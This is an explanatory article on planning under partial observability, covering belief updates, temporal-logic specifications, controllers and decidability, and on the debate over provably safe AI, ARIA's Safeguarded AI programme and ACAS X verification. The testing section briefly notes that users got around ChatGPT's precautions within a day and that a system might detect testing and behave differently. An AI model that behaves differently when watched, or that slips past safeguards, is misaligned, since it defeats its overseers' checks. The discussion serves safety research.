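# Temporal-logic guarantees and learned policies for agents that cannot fully observe their state

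## The hidden state, the policy and the two ways of stating a task

Planning under partial observability means choosing actions for an autonomous agent, such as a robot or an aircraft, whose sensors do not show exactly what state it is in. For example, a robot in an office building may be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of a floor but quite unsure which floor, and it still has to act. To make it act well, a designer needs a mathematical model of how the world responds to actions and produces sensor readings, and a precise statement of the task.

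Two research traditions state the task differently. Researchers in formal methods use mathematical proof to establish that a system behaves correctly. They write the task as a formula in a temporal logic, a language for requirements on how events unfold over time, and then look for a rule for choosing actions that provably meets the formula in a model of the system. Researchers in reinforcement learning write the task as a numerical reward and let a program improve its behaviour by trial and error. Both groups mostly use the same kind of model, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), so their results can be compared and their methods combined.

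### A model with a hidden state

It builds on a simpler model, the Markov decision process (MDP), in which actions can have uncertain outcomes but the agent always knows the current state. An MDP has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and a transition function T, where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. That probability depends only on the current state and action, not on how the world reached that state.

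Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, presented the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model from operations research, to researchers in artificial intelligence. A POMDP is an MDP with a finite set of observations and an observation function O. The agent never sees the state itself. It receives an observation o instead, and O(s′, a, o) is the probability of receiving o after taking action a and reaching state s′.

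A small example is a robot at a crossing. The crossing is clear with probability 0.8 and occupied with probability 0.2, and this does not change over time. The robot can look, cross or give up. Looking does not change the state, and it gives a sensor reading of "clear" with probability 0.9 if the crossing is clear and 0.1 if it is occupied. Errors on successive looks are independent. If the robot crosses, it reaches the far side when the crossing is clear and collides when it is occupied. This POMDP has five states: clear, occupied, and the final states across, collided and given up.

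From its readings the robot can work out how probable each state is. The belief, b, is the probability distribution over hidden states that follows from the actions taken and observations received so far. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns b into a new belief b′:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum uses the old belief to calculate the probability of each state after the action. The factor O then weights each state by how likely it was to produce the observation, and dividing by the overall probability of that observation makes the new probabilities add up to one.

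Looking doesn't change the crossing, so the update only needs the weighting step. One "clear" reading gives the clear state a weight of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and the occupied state a weight of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so the belief that the crossing is clear becomes 0.72 / 0.74, or 0.973. A second "clear" reading changes the weights to 0.648 and 0.002 and the belief to 0.997. The arithmetic is quicker in odds. The robot starts at 4 to 1 in favor of clear, each "clear" reading multiplies the odds by nine, and each "occupied" reading divides them by nine, so one reading of each kind returns the belief to 0.8.

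When actions do change the state, the same rule accounts for both the action's effect and the new observation. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a row of four cells in which the third is a recognisable goal and the other three look alike. An attempt to move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves the agent west, and an agent that would leave the row stays put. Suppose the agent is equally likely to be in any of the three plain cells, tries to move east and does not see the goal. Given both the attempted move and the failure to see the goal, its belief is 0.1 for the first cell and 0.45 each for the second and fourth. If it tries to move east again and still does not see the goal, the probability that it is in the fourth cell rises to 0.736.

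Once the agent has correctly computed its belief, the history of actions and observations adds no further information about the current state, and the agent can maximize its expected reward by choosing actions from the belief alone. This requires an accurate model, because the update uses the model's probabilities. A robot with a wrong sensor model will compute a wrong belief even if its arithmetic is correct.

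For some purposes the exact probabilities matter less than which states remain possible. The belief support is the set of states to which the belief gives more than zero probability. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, use the fact that an agent can update this set from the graph of the model, which shows which transitions and observations can occur but not their probabilities. In return, the agent loses track of how likely each state is. In the crossing example, both readings can occur in both states, so the belief support stays at {clear, occupied} however many "clear" readings arrive, and a robot that crosses only when a collision is impossible will never cross.

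### Policies and the memory they need

A policy is a rule that chooses an action based on the history of actions and observations. In an MDP, the rule usually needs only the current state. In a POMDP, a rule based only on the latest observation would make the agent act identically in every place that looks the same, which Kaelbling and colleagues call "hardly a promising approach". Choosing at random among actions helps somewhat, because the agent sometimes acts correctly in each of the places it confuses and is less likely to get stuck in a loop, but memory helps more.

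*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with five states, three of which produce the same observation, "blue". The agent has to reach a target state with probability at least 0.9. Without memory, it must use the same probabilities of going up or down every time it sees blue. A policy with two memory nodes can go up the first time and down the second, which meets the requirement.

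The second policy is a finite-state controller, whose memory is a finite set of nodes. At each observation, the current node and the observation determine the action (or a probability for each action) and the next node. The agent only has to track its current node and does not have to compute a belief while it runs.

The number of nodes a good controller needs depends on how reliable the sensor is. In the tiger problem of Kaelbling and colleagues, which closely resembles the crossing, an agent stands before two doors. Opening one releases a tiger and gives a reward of −100, while opening the other gives a reward of 10. The agent can also listen, for a reward of −1, and hears the tiger behind the door it is actually behind with probability 0.85. If the agent starts with no information about where the tiger is, the best long-run policy is to listen until it has heard the tiger twice more on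 one side than on the other, then open the opposite door. If the probability of hearing correctly drops to 0.65, the required lead rises to five, and the controller needs more nodes to keep count. Kaelbling and colleagues knew of no advance bound on how large the best controller could be for a problem of a given size.

Memory also helps in more realistic models. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues report a planning study in which a spacecraft had to complete an orbit while avoiding other objects, with only partial information about its own position. The plotted trajectory switched orbits 17 times under a memoryless policy, while the one under a controller with five memory states switched 4 times and was half as long.

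### A task as a formula

To state a task in logic, a designer first picks atomic propositions, which are statements such as "collision" that are true or false in each state. The designer then labels every state of the model with the propositions that are true there. A run of the system is an infinite sequence of states, so it produces an infinite sequence of labels. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced as a specification language in 1977, expresses requirements on these sequences of labels. A task that ends, like the crossing, also produces an infinite sequence if its final state repeats forever.

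LTL formulas combine atomic propositions with "not", "and" and "or" and with four temporal operators. "Next p" holds if p is true one step later. "p until q" holds if q is true at some step and p is true at every step before it. "Eventually p" means that p is true now or at some later step, and "always p" that p is true now and at every later step. These last two are abbreviations: "eventually p" is short for "true until p", and "always p" for "not eventually not p". With □ for "always", ◇ for "eventually" and ¬ for "not", three common requirements look like this:

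- □¬collision: always avoid a collision.
- ◇across: eventually reach the far side.
- □◇depot: visit the depot infinitely often.

The third formula suits patrols and other work that never finishes. A run violates the first formula as soon as there is a collision and satisfies the second as soon as the robot arrives, but no finite part of a run can determine whether it satisfies the third, since the visits may later stop or resume. The crossing robot's whole task, "¬collision until across", combines the first two formulas.

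Infinite sequences are awkward to compute with, so planners translate the formula into an automaton, a finite machine that reads the labels one at a time and updates its state after each. A Büchi automaton accepts a run if the machine passes through its accepting states infinitely often. For □◇depot, two states are enough. The machine enters the accepting state whenever the label contains "depot" and the other state whenever it does not. The automaton for "¬collision until across" has three states, "pending", "achieved" and "failed". The machine leaves "pending" at the first arrival or collision and then stays permanently in the state it enters. Only "achieved" is accepting.

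Other formulas need an automaton with a choice of moves. For example, ◇□depot requires the robot to eventually reach the depot and stay there forever, but no single label marks the start of the permanent stay. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (Zhou, Gao and Yu, 2026) uses limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which handle this with a jump that consumes no label. During planning, the jump becomes an extra action for the agent. By taking it, the agent commits to staying at the depot from then on, and the attempt fails if the robot ever leaves.

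The product construction runs the POMDP and the automaton side by side. A state of the product is a pair (s, q) of a model state and an automaton state. The model moves from s to s′ with its usual probability, and the automaton moves from q to the state determined by the label of s′. A run of the model satisfies the formula if the matching run of the product visits accepting pairs infinitely often. However complicated the original formula was, the planning problem is now to visit certain states again and again. The product is larger than the original model. In one of Zhou and colleagues' test problems, a robot must sample a good rock and then reach an exit without ever touching a bad rock. The automaton for that task has four states, so the product has 1,024 states, compared with 256 in the original POMDP.

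In a POMDP, progress on the task may be hidden. The observations in the product come only from the POMDP, so a robot that is unsure whether it sampled a good rock is equally unsure whether the automaton has advanced. Its belief has to range over pairs (s, q) of POMDP state and automaton state, because a belief over s alone would leave out whether the robot has already done the first part of the task.

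Once the designer has fixed a policy, no choices remain and the model becomes a Markov chain, a system that moves from state to state by chance alone. The satisfaction probability is the probability that a run of this chain meets the formula. *MDP Optimal Control under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2011) defines it this way for MDPs. It depends on both the model and the policy.

If the policy is a finite-state controller, the chain is also finite, so the probability of satisfying the formula can be computed. A finite chain eventually enters a recurrent class, a set of states that it never leaves and all of which it keeps revisiting. With probability one, a run satisfies the formula exactly when it enters a recurrent class that contains an accepting state. *Secure Control under Partial Observability with Temporal Logic Constraints* (2019) uses this to express the satisfaction probability of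 an LTL formula as the probability of reaching such a class, in a setting where an adversary also acts on the system.

Satisfaction with probability one in the model is called almost-sure satisfaction. A designer who can accept less specifies a threshold, for example that the probability of ◇collision is at most 0.005. Checking a given controller against such a threshold is routine for models of moderate size, but finding the best policy among all possible ones is undecidable in general.

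### A task as a reward

The other way to state a task is with a reward function, which gives a number R(s, a) to each step. The agent should maximize the expected total. When the state is hidden, the expected reward of an action is the average of R(s, a) over the belief. The tiger problem is stated this way. It sets no explicit limit on how often the agent may meet the tiger, but its three rewards (10 for opening the safe door, −100 for opening the tiger's door and −1 for listening) imply one. With a single decision left, an agent that is 90 per cent sure that a door is safe expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 from opening it, the same as from listening, so it should open a door only if it is more than 90 per cent sure.

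The total reward over an endless run may be infinite, so planners usually discount future rewards. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward ten steps away counts for about 60 per cent of its value. Kaelbling and colleagues note that the discounted sum equals the expected undiscounted total when the run stops with probability 1 − γ at each step. The LTL operators do not discount later events, so a collision at step 1,000 violates □¬collision just as fully as one at step 1.

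Kaelbling and colleagues compute their policies from a complete and correct model, but a reinforcement learning agent can learn without one. It takes actions, receives rewards and observations, and shifts its policy towards actions that have led to more reward. Early on it often picks actions at random, and as Carr and colleagues point out, some of these will inevitably be harmful, which is why most applications are games or rely on accurate simulators. Under partial observability the policy is often a recurrent neural network, whose internal values carry over from one step to the next and so serve the same purpose as a controller's nodes. With enough data such networks can become very good policies, but training alone does not guarantee that the agent will be safe, either during training or afterwards.

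Some methods use both a formula and a reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (2019) starts from an LTL formula, forms the product of an MDP and the formula's automaton, and derives a reward from the accepting states. The aim is for a policy that maximises expected reward to also maximise the probability of satisfying the formula.

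### How many readings before crossing

Suppose the robot crosses after n "clear" readings in a row and gives up at any other reading. This rule is a finite-state controller that counts to n. A collision happens if the crossing is occupied and the sensor errs n times in a row, which has probability 0.2 × 0.1ⁿ. The robot succeeds if the crossing is clear and the sensor is right n times in a row, which has probability 0.8 × 0.9ⁿ.

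| n | Belief in "clear" on crossing | Collision probability | Success probability | Probability of giving up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.2 | 0.800 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.973 | 0.02 | 0.720 | 0.260 |
| 2 | 0.997 | 0.002 | 0.648 | 0.350 |
| 3 | 0.9997 | 0.0002 | 0.583 | 0.417 |

Each further reading divides the collision probability by ten and multiplies the probability of getting across by 0.9. Suppose the designer requires a collision probability of at most 0.005. With one reading, the probability is four times too high. Two or three readings meet the requirement, but with three the robot gives up more often, so a designer who also wants it to get across as often as possible chooses n = 2. The satisfaction probability of □¬collision is then 0.998, and that of "¬collision until across" is 0.648. This small calculation is a certificate, meaning a checkable result that a stated policy meets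 a stated specification in a stated model.

The figure of 0.002 is the probability, before the robot's first look, that the attempt will end in a collision. At the moment of crossing, the risk is about 0.003, because the attempts in which the robot gave up no longer count. The difference is small, but under a limit of 0.0025 it would determine whether n = 2 is acceptable, so a designer has to specify which probability the limit applies to.

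The rule also makes the robot give up in 35 per cent of attempts, although the crossing is occupied in only 20 per cent. If looking has no penalty, a counter like the one in the tiger problem does better. The robot keeps looking until "clear" readings outnumber "occupied" readings by two, when it crosses, or until "occupied" readings outnumber "clear" readings by two, when it gives up. The collision probability is 0.2 × 1/82, or 0.0024, and the success probability is 0.8 × 81/82, or 0.790. A robot with no counter can still meet the limit by randomising. After each "clear" reading it crosses with probability 3/13 and otherwise looks again, and it gives up at the first "occupied" reading. Its collision probability is exactly 0.005, but it gets across in only 54 per cent of attempts.

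## Why safety work asks for proofs, and what critics answer

A designer who distrusted the crossing robot's certificate could test the robot on a real road many times and count the collisions. AI developers mostly establish safety this way, by testing a system and fixing the bad behaviour they find. Researchers who ask for proofs argue that this is not enough for systems that could do serious harm. They say that tests cannot reach rare failures, while a proof covers every run of a model, and that a proof states its assumptions, so other people can audit them. Most of the dispute is about their further claim that, for at least some important systems, people can make the model and the specification good enough for the result to matter in the real world.

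### How many tests a rare failure takes

If a system fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the probability of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that p is below some limit, a tester needs enough failure-free runs that a system exactly at the limit would have only a 5 per cent chance of matching them. Setting p to the limit and solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an n of about 3/p. For a limit of one in a million, that is about three million runs without a failure, or 342 years of continuous flying for one aircraft if each run is a one-hour flight. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 4.7 million runs in total.

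Good systems often fail such a test too. To show by testing alone that its collision probability is below 0.005, the crossing robot needs 598 attempts without a collision. Its probability under the model is 0.002, which is low enough, yet it would complete all 598 attempts without a collision only about 30 per cent of the time.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper whose co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in. It concludes that the car's failure rate is "probably" below one per million miles. The test supports this conclusion only weakly, because a car that averaged one failure per million miles would still pass it 37 per cent of the time.

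Their main worry is that test conditions may not last, and more runs under the same conditions do not help with that. Other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. An attacker may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs, and a system might detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

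Testers can do better than counting clean runs. Dalrymple and colleagues mention fault trees, a standard engineering technique for calculating a system's failure rate from those of its parts. If two redundant sensors each fail at most once in a thousand uses, and fail independently, both fail together at most once in a million. About 3,000 clean tests of each sensor then support roughly the same bound as three million clean tests of the pair. But this saving depends entirely on assuming independence, so the tester is already reasoning from a small model of the world.

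### The guaranteed safe AI framework

A proof about a model covers all of the model's runs, however rare. The calculation for the crossing includes runs in which the sensor errs twice in a row, without anyone having to wait for one to happen. It also makes explicit that the result depends on three probabilities and on successive errors being independent. Someone who knows the crossing in fog can object that fog that causes an error on the first look will cause one on the second too, raising the collision probability from 0.002 to 0.02. Test reports rarely make their assumptions this easy to challenge. But 598 trials in that fog would produce about twelve collisions even if nobody had thought of fog, so tests remain useful for finding what the modeller overlooked.

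Dalrymple and colleagues generalized this approach into a proposal they call guaranteed safe AI. A system qualifies if it has a quantitative safety guarantee produced from three components, each of which can take weaker or stronger forms.

| Component | What it does | From weakest to strongest | In the crossing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes how the system's outputs affect the world | No model; a black-box simulator; a model that experts have audited; a verified abstraction of physical law; specifications that hold in every possible world | The five-state POMDP |
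| Safety specification | Defines which effects are acceptable | None; hand-written limits on particular harms; everything people might want in every context | Probability of ◇collision at most 0.005 |
| Verifier | Produces the guarantee | None; tests; automated searches for failures; a sound bound on the failure probability; a proof short enough for people to read | 0.2 × 0.1² = 0.002 |

The definition adds three conditions. The specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier has to give a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification with respect to the world model. The world model should cover every future effect of the system that is relevant to the specification, erring on the side of caution where feasible.

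The guarantee can be a proof that the system always meets the specification in the model, or a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, meaning that the true probability in the model is never higher than the bound. The framework also allows an estimate of such a bound that converges to a correct value with more computation, but this is much weaker because the estimate can be wrong at whatever point the computation stops. Dalrymple and colleagues count a verifier as strong only if it gives a sound bound or can at least measure, after a finite time, how much of the system's behaviour it has not yet covered.

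Some advocates want the law to require such guarantees. In *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark argues that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as selling a drug without them is illegal in the United States.

### Large networks and real machines

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the promise of a proof covering every run is of little use for modern AI, because nobody can complete such a proof. He maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing tool with about a million users, and supports formal verification as one approach among several. But even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Treating its floating-point numbers as exact real numbers would simplify the task, but he thinks it would also make the conclusions irrelevant, because numerical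 bugs do occur.

The framework proposed by Dalrymple and colleagues does not require the AI system to be interpretable, as long as the verifier can establish that its outputs meet the specification. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a published reply to Hatfield-Dodds and other critics, describes one such arrangement, the black-box simplex architecture. An advanced controller runs the system for as long as a check shows that a simpler backup controller could still bring it back to safety. The check has to look only about two steps ahead, and if it fails, the backup takes over. The proof then covers the pair of controllers, whatever the advanced one does. However, some tasks have no working backup. For example, a robot that is already in front of a moving car may have no safe action left.

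In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that auditing is difficult because outsiders can check a proof but must also know that the machine in front of them is the one it describes, with the same circuits, no manufacturing defects and no hidden back door. *In response to critiques* proposes cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system, but concedes that these need trustworthy hardware, and the problem remains open in 2026.

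### Whether the model can be good enough

Dickson's central objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and nobody has a complete set of symbolic rules for the physical world. He points to the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers verified that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of the failure risk. On those figures, perfect software would lower the chance of failure from about 50 to about 40 per cent. Self-driving cars also come without proofs that they will not crash, even though their makers have large budgets and lives are at stake.

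He adds that the threats people worry about most are harder to model than a landing. Predicting precisely what a new virus will do to a person would require simulating some 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, leading researchers simulated one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. A whole-body simulation would also need a starting state, and a Google project that took years to map one-millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

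Hatfield-Dodds makes a related point about the whole framework. Someone who proves a system safe relative to a world model still has to show that the model matches the world, so he says "you've just moved it around a bit". He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

In reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* distinguishes a precise model from a sound one. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is imprecise, but if the prediction is true, it can support a proof that nothing overheats. Such a model doesn't need complete data about the starting state. It can leave some quantities open without giving them probabilities, and the proof then has to work for every value they might take. For the virus, the post suggests checking whether any viral protein could let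 the virus into a human cell, which requires modelling only small patches of cell membrane. The check would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, but according to the post, a virus that passed it could not infect people.

This answers the demand for a complete simulation, but a very cautious model can keep an agent from acting. For example, a crossing robot that tracks only which states are possible never crosses. The narrower check also leaves out some cases. Dickson mentions DNA inserted directly into a cell with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which a test for cell entry would miss.

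The claim that a model is sound also needs evidence, and the earlier testing arithmetic applies to it. If the only reason to believe an assumption is that nobody has seen it fail, then confidence that it fails less than once in a million uses takes about three million observations. Moving the problem into the model makes it easier when the assumptions have better support than that, for example from physics or the mechanical limits of a machine, or when many systems can share the model and the work it requires. Where the assumptions are as uncertain as the original claim, Hatfield-Dodds is right that little has changed.

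Dalrymple and colleagues make three replies. First, they say a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proven safe for n steps in the model is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of one in a million, that lower bound falls to 37 per cent after a million steps, so long guarantees need extremely reliable models or regular renewal. Second, they argue that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably must operate in a world predictable enough to model. This is less convincing, because a verifier has to cover every plan, while an attacker needs to predict the outcome of only one. Third, they note that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that building a world model at least requires writing them down.

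Developers can also check the assumptions while the system runs. A runtime monitor compares incoming data with the model's predictions and switches to a more cautious policy when they disagree. If the crossing robot always looks twice and its errors are independent, the two readings should differ 18 per cent of the time. In the fog they never differ. After 16 crossings the monitor has good reason to reject the model, under which there is only a 4 per cent chance of seeing no disagreement. By then, however, a robot that crosses on two "clear" readings has had a 28 per cent chance of a collision. A monitor can catch an error that shows up in the data before it does harm, but it cannot distinguish two matching wrong readings from two matching right ones.

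The two sides disagree less about scope than their papers' titles suggest. Dickson takes the advocates to be promising failure rates of zero, and expects at best guarantees about rough approximations over short periods. The reply accepts that guarantees may be short-lived and suggests verifying a system again before each new period of use. It also says the approach suits fields with solid science behind them, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but is not promising for chatbots.

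Writing the specification is also difficult. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that specifying correct behaviour has fundamental limits, and that even simplified versions of the problem of a system checking the meaning of its own outputs are NP-complete, which means no known method solves them quickly in every case. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a word like "harm" is vague and that a measurable stand-in can stop matching it once a system optimises for the stand-in. *In response to critiques* recommends specifying only which states the system must not enter, rather than everything people want. This works best where people already agree on what counts as a failure.

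### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

The largest publicly funded test of these ideas is a British programme that Dalrymple started at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it has £59 million in funding. It began in 2024 and aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. Its founders hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only with a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

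In November 2025 ARIA dropped the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. The agency moved £18 million from that work to software tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. It later cancelled a funding round for applications that control physical systems, but let the first-round projects finish.

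Nora Ammann has since taken over as director, and Dalrymple is now a technical adviser. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI: Programme Thesis* (2026) that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Eight projects share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure, with targets ranging from containing AI agents to code on Android phones. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

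Software is also where Dickson thinks proofs work. Ammann cites an earlier American programme whose verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter. ARIA attributes the change to speed and urgency, not to a failure to model physical systems, so the change does not settle the argument about those systems. Some of ARIA's theory work still concerns physical systems. Its *Funded projects* lists an active project on certificates for temporal logic that use supermartingales, quantities whose expected value never rises as a random system runs.

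### Aircraft collision avoidance

Collision avoidance between aircraft is a good test of the argument because the system is physical and everyone agrees on the specification. The US Federal Aviation Administration led the development of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed when another aircraft comes too close. It is designed to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

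*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) describes how the system's designers began by building a Markov decision process with rewards and with probabilities that each aircraft will climb, descend or turn. A near collision has a large negative reward, and an advisory to the pilot has a small negative reward because needless advisories are disruptive. A computer then calculated the expected total reward of each possible advisory at each point on a grid of positions and speeds, and stored the results in a table of scores. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between grid points and picks the advisory with the highest score. Because its sensors leave the state of the encounter uncertain, it averages the scores over a weighted set of possible states, much as an agent averages rewards over its belief.

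The ACAS X table is too large to verify directly. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) puts the number of cases at half a trillion or more. No system could guarantee safety in every situation, because two aircraft can already be too close for any manoeuvre to help. Jeannin and colleagues instead worked out a safe region for each advisory, which is the set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory will avoid a near collision.

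For an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, the weakest response that complies is to accelerate upwards at a quarter of gravity until the aircraft reaches that rate, and then hold it. Climbing harder only puts the aircraft higher, so the other aircraft, the intruder, is in the safe region if at every moment of this weakest climb it is either more than 500 feet away horizontally or more than 100 feet below. If both aircraft start level at the same altitude, the climb takes about 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet. At a closing speed of 500 knots, the advisory is then safe if they start at least 0.9 nautical miles apart.

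In a more cautious model, Jeannin and colleagues also allow the pilot five seconds to react, and in the worst case the pilot spends them accelerating downwards at a third of gravity. The aircraft then needs about 30 seconds to get clear, and the required distance is much longer, at 4.2 nautical miles.

*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) proves that if an encounter starts in a safe region, no near collision follows, however long the encounter lasts. In this main theorem, the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X can repeatedly keep its current advisory or issue a new one that is safe at that moment, and the pilot can respond with any acceleration that complies. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checked the proof.

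To connect the theorem to the real system, the researchers compared the safe regions with the advisory at each grid point of the table. This showed where the table was provably safe and where following its advice could lead to a near collision. They reported these counterexamples to the ACAS X developers while the system was still in development. Not every mismatch was a real danger, because the first version of the method rejected any advisory that was not safe to follow forever, even if ACAS X would have corrected it in time. The method in the 2016 paper therefore also accepts advisories that a later advisory can make safe, and Jeannin and colleagues say this refinement exposed unexpected behaviour in the system. The proof was at least as useful for finding faults as for giving assurance.

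The early theorems assume that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed. Cleaveland and colleagues removed that assumption by treating the encounter as a game in which the intruder can manoeuvre, even unhelpfully. They prove that from suitable starting conditions the pilot always has some manoeuvre that avoids a collision. The intruder's acceleration still needs a limit, since nobody can guarantee an escape from a more agile aircraft. The pilot also has to choose a suitable response to the advisory, whereas in the earlier model any response that complied with it was safe.

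*Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) reports that the original ACAS X proof took hundreds of hours of human work, and presents a method that derives an explicit description of the safe region automatically. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) shows how to carry the safety theorem over from one description of the region to another without starting again. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, poses a different problem. Researchers have trained neural networks to replace its large table, so a verifier has to analyze the networks' arithmetic.

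Jeannin and colleagues openly assume that the aircraft knows the positions and speeds exactly, and this is their most important assumption for an agent that cannot fully observe its state. Their proof leaves out all sensor noise, although ACAS X has to work with it. A cautious model could allow for some of the error. If the altitude difference might be off by a constant 50 feet, one could prove safety with a vertical margin of 150 feet instead of 100. An error in vertical speed is harder to allow for because its effect on altitude grows with time. An error of 100 feet per minute adds another 50 feet in half a minute.

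The proof also does not cover the adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight for nearby ground or to coordinate with other equipped aircraft, and the comparison at grid points does not establish what happens between those points. The proof cannot ensure that pilots follow the system's instructions. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after the older collision avoidance system and air traffic control gave conflicting instructions. Evidence on all these issues has to come from simulation, flight tests and experience in service.

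## Which guarantees can be decided at all

The ACAS X proofs assume that the aircraft knows all positions and speeds exactly. In a finite model with that property, an MDP, a computer can find the highest achievable probability of meeting a safety or reachability requirement in time polynomial in the size of the model. Hiding the state makes this much harder. How much harder depends on which of three questions the designer asks:

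- Does this particular finite-state controller meet the specification?
- Does any policy meet it with probability one?
- Does any policy meet it with a probability above some threshold, such as 0.99?

A computer can always answer the question about a particular controller. It can also answer the question about probability one for many common requirements, though the calculation is sometimes very long. The threshold question is undecidable, meaning no algorithm answers it correctly for every POMDP.

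### Checking one controller

A POMDP and a finite-state controller together form a Markov chain whose states are pairs (s, m) of a POMDP state and a memory node. *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* (Chatterjee and Chmelík, 2014) breaks each step of the chain into three parts: the controller picks an action according to m, the world moves to s′, and the controller uses the new observation to move to m′. The probability of going from (s, m) to (s′, m′) is the product of the three probabilities, summed over the possible actions.

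For the crossing robot that looks until one kind of reading leads by two, this comes down to a few linear equations. Suppose the crossing is clear, and let h₀, h₁ and h₋₁ be the probabilities that the robot eventually crosses when "clear" leads by 0, 1 and −1. One more reading changes the lead by one, so

h₁ = 0.9 + 0.1h₀,  h₋₁ = 0.9h₀,  h₀ = 0.9h₁ + 0.1h₋₁.

Substituting gives h₀ = 0.81 + 0.18h₀, so the robot crosses with probability 81/82. Swapping 0.9 and 0.1 gives 1/82 for an occupied crossing. A larger controller produces more equations of the same kind, and software can solve millions of them.

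### Asking whether a good policy exists

The other two questions cover all policies, including those with unlimited memory. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) completed the list of answers for probability one and for positive probability (any probability above zero). *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol, 2013) collects the results for thresholds.

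| Requirement | Probability one | Positive probability | Threshold between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, such as □¬collision | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | Undecidable |
| Reachability, such as ◇across | EXPTIME-complete | NLOGSPACE-complete | Undecidable |
| Visiting infinitely often, such as □◇depot | EXPTIME-complete | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Eventually staying, such as ◇□depot | Undecidable | EXPTIME-complete | Undecidable |
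| Source | Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger | Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger | Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol |

An EXPTIME-complete problem can be solved in time that grows at most exponentially with the size of the model, but no algorithm can avoid exponential growth in the worst case. An NLOGSPACE-complete problem is far easier, about as hard as finding a path through a graph. Reaching a target with positive probability only requires that a path to it exists, because an agent that acts at random will follow any given path with some probability. An LTL formula can combine "infinitely often" with "eventually always", so the problems in all three columns are undecidable for LTL as a whole.

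By looking for long enough, the crossing robot can make its chance of choosing correctly between crossing and giving up as close to one as it likes, but never exactly one. Whether a POMDP's objective can be met with probability arbitrarily close to one is undecidable for reachability but EXPTIME-complete for safety.

### The belief-support construction

The algorithms for probability one replace the POMDP with a finite graph whose nodes are belief supports. A program builds it as follows:

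1. Start with the set of states that are possible at the outset.
2. For each action, collect every state that the action could lead to from any member of the set.
3. For each observation the agent might then receive, keep only the collected states that could produce it. Each non-empty result is a new belief support.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every new support until no more appear.

A POMDP with n states has at most 2ⁿ − 1 supports, or about a million for 20 states. Each extra state roughly doubles this bound, which is why the running time is exponential.

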